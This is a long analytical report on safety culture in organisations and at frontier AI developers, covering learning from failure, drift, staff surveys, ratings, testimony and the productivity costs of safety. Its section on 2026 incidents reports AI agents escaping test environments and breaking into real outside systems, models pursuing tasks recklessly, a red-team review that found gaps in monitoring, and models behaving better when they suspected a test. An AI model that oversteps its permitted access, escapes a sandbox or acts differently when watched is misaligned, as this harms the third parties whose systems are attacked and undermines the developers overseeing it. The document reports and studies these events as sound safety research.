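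The statistical evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the standard method in this field, which estimates how the chance of failure changes with the number of past successes and failures. Madsen and Desai used a version of it. The paper applies the method to randomly generated records of 1,000 events, in which every event had a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning could have taken place. The method still usually found strong evidence of learning. In one such record, each past failure seemed to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points.

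The error comes from grouping launches by the organisation's number of past failures. For example, the group that starts after an organisation's second failure ends with its third, so every launch in it succeeds except the last. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and this is offset in the calculation by a protective effect of past failures that may not exist.

When the researchers used a better method on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another one more likely soon afterwards. They didn't reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai could still be right about rocket launches. Rocket engineers also have more time than surgeons to investigate a failure before their next attempt. But the rocket study is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a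 better method.

### How drug companies forget

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, examines how long lessons last. The researchers studied 146 drug companies, 33% of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, as one of them explains in Avnet's *Never Again…*. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and tested their drugs more. They also ran larger clinical trials and published more articles about the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*.

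The effect then faded as the public and the media lost interest and the absence of another failure gave companies a false sense of security. Launching new products or cutting costs came to seem more urgent. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes this as a cycle of learning and forgetting, whereas earlier researchers had mostly thought that an organisation either learned from its mistakes or did not.

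The researchers argue that a serious error pushes a company toward safety and away from other goals, such as innovation. This could help explain why companies change back, since they eventually have to attend to the goals they neglected. A later simulation, *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, suggests that how long a company takes to respond to one error affects how well it learns in later cycles.

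The study has the advantage of including many companies that had no serious error. But patents and clinical trials are indirect signs of a company's priorities. A company might apply for fewer patents because a scandal had used up its money, and more testing doesn't necessarily mean fewer injured patients. Some decline in attention may be sensible if the company has fixed the problem permanently, but the company risks also dropping the precautions that were preventing the problem from recurring.

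The most useful lesson for an AI developer is that the months after an incident are a good time to pay for automatic safeguards. Public attention gives managers a reason to approve expensive changes during that period. Changes that need constant effort, such as extra meetings, will probably fade.

### Are AI developers already drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that frontier developers already show the patterns that preceded earlier disasters. They describe four mechanisms, including "structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for how dividing work between departments keeps information from the people who need it.

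| Mechanism | Earlier case | What Barkett and colleagues see at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | After delays to the shuttle programme, engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with damaged seals made the next approval easier | People treat good test scores and uneventful launches as evidence of safety |
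| Structural secrecy | Staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with small faults informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA | Developers write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them |

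Their most worrying claim is that a company can drift while following all its own safety procedures. If a developer's reviewers accept a slightly worse result at each launch, every launch will pass its review. This differs from symbolic compliance because the paperwork would still match the work.

The evidence for the four mechanisms varies. Anyone can check the claim about oversight by reading the companies' frameworks, although state laws and outside testers have begun to reduce developers' control. The claim about secrecy relies heavily on accounts from safety researchers who resigned in protest, and satisfied people had less reason to speak publicly. The claim about false assurance is plausible, but confirming that earlier successes had lowered anyone's standards would require records of launch decisions.

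Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. Departures of safety staff and changes to safety policies could mean either that standards are slipping or that companies are learning under difficult conditions. AI faults are also harder to measure than a damaged seal, and AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

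They suggest telling learning from drift by looking at what prompts a company to change its policies. A company that is learning would change them in response to new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them in response to competitors' actions. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its implied promise to pause shows how hard this test would be to apply. Anthropic cited competition, but it had also learned that evidence about its thresholds was often unclear, which counts as new information. Because a single revision can fit both explanations, researchers would have to compare many revisions at several companies.

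### The problem of picking disasters

The Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases are famous because they ended in accidents. Organisations that tolerated similar departures from their rules but never had an accident aren't investigated in the same depth. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases can't show how often such departures end in failure.

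A hypothetical example shows how misleading such cases can be. Suppose 400 of 1,000 organisations are drifting, and 1% of them have a disaster, as do 0.1% of the other 600. That makes four disasters among the drifting organisations and, on average, 0.6 among the rest. Investigators would find drift behind almost nine in ten disasters, but 99% of the drifting organisations would have had none. Drift would still be worth preventing, because it would multiply the risk by ten.

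Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. NASA's engineers had many concerns besides the O-rings that failed on Challenger, and most never led to the loss of a shuttle. An AI developer similarly gets odd test results constantly, and it would never release anything if it treated each one as a warning of disaster.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying organisations before the outcome is known. The NASA study of uncrewed missions and the study of drug companies both did something like this by including many missions and companies that had no disaster. They support the narrower claims that people overlook near misses when leaders neglect safety, and that attention to safety fades. Neither study estimates how likely a drifting organisation is to have a catastrophe.

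### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on it, *The Hugging Face Incident and the Road Ahead*, on August 26. Barkett and colleagues cite the report as evidence that their concern is no longer hypothetical.

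An outside review then found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that when the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI said it now monitored every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

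This is a substantial change to the company's routine, because it covers training as well as evaluation rather than just repairing one test environment. It is unclear from the sequence of events whether the breach, the outside review or earlier plans prompted it. If OpenAI needed outsiders to point out the gap, that would be a reason to use outside reviews rather than rely on the company to find such gaps alone.

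Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) names two causes. The first was a configuration mistake that connected the models to the internet, although Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation. The second was bad behaviour by the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases.

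Anthropic deserves credit for naming both causes, since it could have blamed the configuration alone. Correcting the configuration would be single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would also mean asking whether anyone should run such tests where one mistake can connect them to the internet, and whether staff relied too much on the models behaving well if that happened.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September. This suggests a weakness in how AI developers across the industry test their models. The disclosure dates don't show whether any of these incidents happened after the first warnings, so we can't tell from them whether the companies failed to learn from one another.

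In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute says that no harm resulted, which makes this a near miss, but it still investigated, replaying the scenario with changes (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common.

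AI developers can rerun an incident many times and change one detail each time, whereas NASA could not relaunch Challenger in warmer weather. This gives developers a way around the shortage of cases that March and his co-authors described. But when the institute tried newer Claude models, they attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour might not carry over to a situation they believed was real. Reruns also can't reproduce the decisions of the people who set up the test, so a developer still has to interview its staff about those decisions.

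Public disclosures show only part of how a company learns. State laws require reports of some serious incidents, but companies have much more freedom over what they tell the public about smaller ones. Edmondson's hospital study is a reason not to rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because the most open company could look like the most dangerous. Counts of the near misses staff report internally and of the resulting repairs the company completes would be more informative.

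By early December 2026 only a few months had passed, and the drug companies' attention to safety also rose soon after their errors. A better time to judge OpenAI's new monitoring will be after several launches without an incident, when a manager short of time or computing power proposes leaving some runs unmonitored.

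## How can anyone tell whether an AI developer has a good safety culture?

Nobody outside a frontier developer can yet judge its safety culture with much confidence. The best-tested measure is an anonymous survey of staff, and no frontier developer appears to have published one about safety. Outsiders have to rely on ratings of companies' documents, what companies do at launches, and what current and former staff choose to say. If a manager proposes leaving some training runs unmonitored, the public will probably hear of it only if someone resigns or something goes wrong.

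| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead | What frontier developers have made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Whether staff think managers would put safety ahead of a deadline | Staff may give the answers managers want, or trust precautions that don't work | Apparently nothing on safety climate |
| Use of reporting channels | Whether people report problems and the company fixes them | A low count can mean few problems or frightened staff | Policies, but apparently few figures |
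| Outside ratings | What a company has promised and disclosed | Good documents can hide bad habits | Enough documents for several ratings |
| Conduct at launches | What a company gave up for safety | A delay may have commercial reasons | Some cancelled or restricted releases, but rarely the advice behind them |
| Staff testimony | Pressures and events that documents leave out | The people who speak may not be typical | Essays, posts and interviews |

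### How safety-climate surveys work

For his 1980 study, Zohar surveyed workers at 20 Israeli factories about managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the required pace of work, and whether working safely helped people get promoted. Workers at the same factory tended to agree, and factories with better scores had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective.

Later surveys focus on what happens when safety competes with speed, because almost any manager will say that safety matters. An AI developer could ask its engineers to rate a statement such as "My manager would delay a launch to investigate an odd test result" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

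A team's average answer is not enough, because a climate is something people share. Researchers often check this with a simple formula:

agreement = 1 − s²/2

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, and 2 is the variance expected if people picked randomly among the five options. A team in which everyone answers 3 scores 1. A team split evenly between 2 and 4 also averages 3, but its variance is about 1, so it scores only about 0.5. Researchers commonly want a score of at least 0.7 before they treat the average as the team's climate.

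In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues pooled the research on how well such surveys predict behaviour and accidents. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One person's view of the climate | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| A team's shared view | 0.51 | −0.39 |

A correlation of −0.39 is useful but far from decisive. If both measures followed a bell curve, a team in the worse half for climate would have about a 63% chance of being in the worse half for accidents, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of −0.14, the chance would be about 54%. Team averages probably predict accidents better because they smooth out individual quirks.

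The figures for behaviour may be too high, since the same people often rated both the climate and their own conduct. The link with accidents runs in both directions. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in 2010 that injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries, presumably because people who have seen a colleague get hurt think worse of their employer. Still, in a study Zohar published in 2000, climate surveys of 53 work groups at one company predicted minor injuries over the following five months.

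A good overall survey result can also hide a worrying answer. In March 2010, about five weeks before Deepwater Horizon exploded, reviewers hired by Transocean surveyed the rig's crew. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, the reviewers judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. But 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

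These studies mostly concern injuries to the workers who answered the questions. A factory worker can see that a machine has no guard, but an engineer at an AI developer may trust a safety test that doesn't work. A survey of engineers could therefore show whether they feel free to report problems and whether managers make time for safety, but not whether the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Overconfident staff might give the company excellent scores.

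Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice may already run such surveys privately, because the Code lists them as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. xAI comes closest to promising to publish one. Its framework lists an employee survey among the information the company intends to release, but the survey is about "important future developments of AI", which sounds more like a question about technology than about how xAI treats safety.

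### Reporting channels and launches

Companies publish more about how staff can report a concern than about what happens to the reports. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. OpenAI says it tracks and investigates every report. These arrangements are sensible, but they don't show whether staff use them, and Edmondson's hospital study suggests that even the number of reports would be hard to interpret.

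Launch decisions can be more revealing because holding back a model costs money. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. This is evidence that the company will hold back a model, but it is weaker evidence about safety culture, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions either.

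Holding back a product that works is a stronger sign of a good safety culture. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because of what hackers could do with it, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* recounts. Anthropic gave up sales, though it probably gained some publicity.

Judging a company by its release dates also overlooks the risks of using a model internally before release. OpenAI has disclosed that outside testers finished some of their work only after its own staff had been using a model widely for some time. A company could therefore handle a launch carefully even if its staff had already used the model for months without proper precautions.

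### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, published in July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

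Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
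| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The governance grade combines four indicators: the company's legal structure, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and its "reporting culture". Only the last covers whether staff feel able to raise concerns. The experts judge it from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents, without surveying staff.

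Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of the process that follow a report, such as checking that the system works. The experts found that policy and conduct often differed. For example, they considered Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. This difference between policy and conduct is the index's most useful finding about culture, because a rating based only on documents, such as SaferAI's, would miss it.

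The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture. A company that publishes little will score badly even if its safety habits are good. The experts disagreed about how to treat companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which had disclosed almost nothing about whistleblowing but had no reported cases of retaliation. Mistral, whose models anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI.

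The institute's own views also affect the overall grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's questions. A careful company could reasonably refuse to do either. Neither indicator is part of the governance grade.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the grades predict anything, though researchers have done this for climate surveys. The evidence for this edition also predates the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the following months. Those events can't show whether the experts ranked the two companies correctly, because a company may disclose more incidents only because it is more open.

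### What staff have said about OpenAI

Departing safety staff have long criticized OpenAI publicly. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) noted that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike and left the same week, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

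Calvin French-Owen gave a more favourable account in July 2025, after about a year as an engineer at OpenAI. In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that safety was more of a priority than readers of the company's critics might guess. He said that many people worked on it, focusing on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons more than on AI seeking power. He also said that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. His account suggests that a lack of publications need not mean a lack of effort. However, he worked on the coding agent Codex, so he saw the safety work mostly from outside.

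David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the company's safety reports. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appeared. He wrote that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

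Robinson traced the problem to people whose confidence had helped them succeed. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. He asked companies to hire such people and to hold off on much more capable systems until scientists had learned how to make models behave well when nobody is watching.

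The dispute that followed was about what companies can learn from trial and error. OpenAI calls its trial-and-error method "iterative deployment". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea, according to a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. He still thinks companies should learn from use what they can't learn any other way. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up releases without teaching the company much. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the method had been a great success, and that if further scaling now looks too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment.

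Brundage's distinction is more useful for judging a company. Robinson is right that anyone who waits for problems before adding safeguards will have problems. Waiting is tolerable while those problems are small and reversible, like the outages an error budget allows, but it is indefensible when one failure could do lasting harm or when the company could have found the flaw before release.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, Mint reported. In the statements that news outlets quoted, it did not address Robinson's point about expertise from other industries.

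Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", and agreed that safety engineering from other fields had not taken enough root in AI. But he described the failing as recent, saying that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient for the latest models. Robinson also described the need for stronger practices as new. Mowshowitz disagreed with both, arguing that a company should prepare for dangerous systems before it builds them.

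### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. Its stated reason was that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. At least two of the three worked on safety. All three had posted about AI risk in the preceding weeks, and one had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

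KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'* reports that the BBC understood OpenAI had not dismissed the workers for raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, and handling secrets carefully is part of securing model weights. But outsiders can't examine OpenAI's investigation, so they can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate or whether the company would have treated employees who were less critical of it the same way.

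The remaining staff may go on speaking freely if they think the three broke a clear rule, but they may become more careful if they suspect, even wrongly, that criticism played a part. A climate survey taken before and after the dismissals would help to show which happened. The law may also make staff cautious, because California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the authorities and to managers, and someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator may have less protection.

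### Mixed accounts of Anthropic

Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now faces similar criticism from its own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

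Those endorsements suggest that some insiders thought the company's precautions were inadequate, which is a bad sign, but also that they felt secure enough to say so publicly, which is a good one. Curi found that leading AI companies give researchers a great deal of freedom to speak, partly because the best researchers are hard to replace. Ordinary engineers have less bargaining power and may feel less free to speak.

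Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, wrote that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that the effort shows, especially among technical staff. He had also met employees who expected to muddle through because they thought Anthropic was better run than its rivals. These are one outsider's impressions of people he happened to talk to, but they show how employees can believe strongly in safety and still be complacent about whether their company is achieving it.

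### How much the testimony can prove

The number of public critics is weak evidence of how many employees share their views. Suppose five people from a company with 5,000 employees resign and speak out. This could happen if 10% of the staff are seriously worried and 1% of those speak publicly, or if half are seriously worried and only 0.2% of those do.

People also have different reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. Employees who stay usually hold equity, which gives them a reason not to damage the company. Some critics also hold it after they leave, and Coxon has pledged to donate his, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, the month he resigned. Until that month, OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition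 after the news site Vox reported it. People who left earlier had this reason to keep quiet, so their silence is not a sign that they were satisfied.

Testimony is most valuable when it is specific enough to check or goes against the speaker's interests. Leike's complaint about computing power gained support when journalists reported how little his team had received. OpenAI could easily test Robinson's claim about expertise by counting the people it has hired from aviation or nuclear power. Achiam's agreement is more credible because he was criticising his own company's practices. A general verdict that a culture is "broken" is harder to assess, even from someone as well placed as Robinson.

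Developers sometimes let outsiders see more than documents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to its offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). By early December it had also agreed to let in some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Evaluators working inside a company can compare what a policy requires with what engineers do, although the company decides which rooms and records they see.

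### What a developer could publish

A developer could give outsiders better evidence of its safety culture by surveying its staff anonymously about safety and publishing the results. It should have an outside organisation run the survey, ask the same questions every year, and promise in advance to publish the results. It should not tie managers' bonuses to the scores, or managers will start coaching their staff on how to answer.

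A staff survey's response rate matters as much as its result. If 60% of staff reply and 80% of those say they feel free to raise concerns, the true share across the company could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The developer should also report safety specialists' answers separately, because they know the subject best. Suppose 30% of its 500 specialists think leaders would delay a launch for safety, along with 80% of its other 4,500 employees. The company could truthfully announce that 75% of its staff think so, even though most of its specialists disagree.

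A developer could also publish a record of its launch decisions. For each model, the record would show how long testers had, whether safety reviewers asked for a delay or stronger safeguards, and whether leaders agreed. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders would learn a good deal even from a count of how often leaders use it. If reviewers had never asked for a delay in a dozen launches, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the reviewers felt able to.

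The developer could disclose how many concerns staff raised, how long they took to resolve and how many led to a change. If it plants harmless faults to test its engineers, it could publish the share they reported. It could also compare how often safety staff and other engineers leave, and release the text of its exit agreements.

An outside auditor could address the selection problem by interviewing staff chosen at random. This may soon be possible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Suppose an auditor asks 30 randomly chosen engineers whether anyone has pressed them to skip a safety check in the past year. If all 30 answer honestly and none says yes, the auditor can be about 95% confident that this has happened to fewer than one in ten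 of the developer's engineers. To get honest answers, the auditor would have to keep the engineers' names from their managers.

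## Do safety practices lower output or raise it?

A manager who presses engineers to skip a safety check usually assumes that the check lowers output. It probably does that week, because it takes time the engineers could have spent on other work. Over a year, the same check may raise output by preventing breakdowns, rework and the loss of customers' trust. Researchers studying factories, mines and power plants have found both results. In the best trials, modest safety requirements had no detectable cost for companies, while much larger efforts at coal mines were expensive.

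The answer also depends on what counts as output. A mine can measure tons of coal per hour of work, and a company can look at its sales or whether it stays in business. An AI developer might care most about how soon it releases a model or how useful the model is to customers. Holding back an unreliable model delays its release but may make it more useful. No published study appears to have measured the overall effect of safety work on a frontier developer's output, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

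### Time spent and time saved

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how both effects can occur in one team. The team works 100 hours a week and spends s of them on safety checks. Without any checks, faults would spoil 30% of its other work, and every ten hours of checks divide that share by about 2.7. Its useful output, in hours, is then

(100 − s)(1 − 0.3e^(−s/10))

| Hours of checks | Hours of other work | Hours that faults spoil | Useful output |
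|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | 95 | 17 | 78 |
| 11 | 89 | 9 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 3 | 77 |
| 30 | 70 | 1 | 69 |

The first five hours of checks add almost eight hours of useful work. Output peaks at about 11 hours of checks. After that, few faults remain, so further checks take more time than they save. At 30 hours, the team gets slightly less done than it would with no checks.

Researchers would be right to conclude that safety work makes up for the time it takes if they watched teams go from no checks to five hours, and that it lowers output if they watched teams go from 20 hours to 30. In real companies, the benefits also tend to come later than the lost output, as in the capability trap, so a short study can make safety work look worse for output than it is.

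### Inspections, committees and pamphlets

California's workplace safety agency chooses some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Random selection helps researchers separate the effect of inspections from differences between careful and careless firms. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or survival.

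The agency chose the inspected companies at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they didn't know which companies had entered the random selection without being chosen. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the causal evidence as only moderate. The two groups had similar injury records and business results before the inspections, though, which makes a large error less likely.

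Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. Some saving is plausible, because injuries cost American employers money through insurance for their workers. But a study of 409 pairs of companies could easily miss a small loss of sales, which could also add up to billions across a whole economy.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which the lottery records had survived. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes the results for 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Those selected by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers found no significant effect on any business outcome. The true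 benefit of an inspection was probably larger than 3%, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later. In a further analysis of the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

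A lasting change in how people work might cost more than a brief inspection, and a trial in Bangladesh tested such a change. After a factory collapse killed more than 1,100 garment workers in 2013, the government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. For *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, Boudreau (2023) worked with 29 clothing companies that bought from 84 factories. The companies enforced the law first at a randomly chosen half of the factories, with some training and six months of close monitoring.

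The committees met more often and assessed more risks. Visits to the factories' medical clinics fell by 15–16%, while official injury records rose slightly, probably because workers reported more minor injuries. Boudreau's estimates of the effect on labour productivity were positive, though mostly not statistically significant, and they suggest that a loss of more than about 2.4–3.4% is unlikely. That limit is more useful to a manager than a finding of "no effect" alone. The gains came mainly at well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

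*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an even cheaper measure in Chile, covering 12,761 firms of up to 50 workers. Managers in one group got a letter about working with staff on safety, along with pamphlets to share with them. The pamphlets named the firm's main risks and said that a safety expert had recently visited and given the manager a plan. Accidents per worker fell by 15%, and the firms did not hire more people. The trial used the number of workers as its measure of cost, so it doesn't show whether each worker produced as much as before.

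The letters and pamphlets worked best at firms that already had some safety practices but lacked others. Brahm and colleagues suggest this is because the least safe firms first had to make expensive basic repairs, while the safest had little left to gain. The effect was also stronger where firms had fewer competitors and fewer workers changed jobs. Both findings are discouraging for frontier developers, which compete fiercely and hire quickly, although the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

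All these employers stood to gain from fewer injuries, because injured workers miss shifts and may claim compensation. But an AI developer saves no wages or insurance premiums by preventing harm to people outside the company. The trials are therefore a better guide to practices that also protect the developer's own work, such as reliable tests and complete logs, than to work on preventing rare catastrophes.

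### Coal mines after a disaster

Mines are a harder test because their managers sometimes have to slow production to keep people alive. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied what happened at American mines between 2000 and 2014 after a disaster at another mine in the same state. They defined a disaster as an accident that killed at least five people. A disaster can frighten workers and managers, and can make the public and the courts less forgiving of the next accident.

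In the second year after a disaster, less serious accidents at the other mines fell by 18% and the rate of deaths fell by 80%. Coal production per hour of work fell by 11%. In separate census data, the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%. Government inspectors did not visit the other mines more often, so the mines seem to have changed because an accident would now cost them more.

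Gowrisankaran and colleagues then compared the costs and benefits in dollars. Valuing each prevented death at $6.5 million, they estimated that fewer deaths and injuries were worth $1.93 per hour worked. To make up for the lost coal, a mine would have to spend an extra $4.84 per hour on wages, or 2.51 times as much. If each prevented death is valued at $9 million, the top of the range they cite, the cost is still about 1.9 times the benefit. The two are equal at nearly $18 million.

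Only a handful of American coal mines had disasters during those years, so the estimates depend on few events. After these disasters, the industry may also have adopted some precautions that slowed work without preventing accidents. The researchers also found that after a single death at a mine, less serious accidents there fell by 14% with no significant loss of productivity.

A 2006 law introduced fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" safety violations at mines. A second mining study, *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020), found that after regulators cited a mine for one, injuries fell by 20% and productivity fell by 6%. The lost production was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries, a smaller gap than in the first study.

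Older research looked for such losses across the whole economy. U.S. productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, soon after the country set up national agencies for workplace safety and the environment. In 1987 the economist Wayne Gray compared 450 manufacturing industries and attributed about 30% of their slowdown to the two kinds of regulation together. *OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries*, a later conference paper on the same question, found larger losses from environmental rules than from safety rules, and smaller or less certain losses in later periods. The weaker effect in later periods would make sense if much of the loss came from adjusting to new rules.

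Comparisons between whole industries can't easily separate the effects of regulation from those of everything else that happened in the 1970s. Standard productivity figures also count a safety officer's hours as a cost but leave out the injuries she prevents. A factory's measured productivity could therefore fall even though the factory was doing what the public wanted.

### Survival and selling electricity

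Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that organisations with safe workplaces were generally more likely to close, the opposite of what most of the researchers had expected. *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, published by the Fisher College of Business at a co-author's university, reports that organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without.

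The study counted only injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or threatened permanent disability, because employers can't easily hide those. The pattern was strongest among larger, older companies. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and expensive claims were more likely to threaten companies that were small, young or growing quickly.

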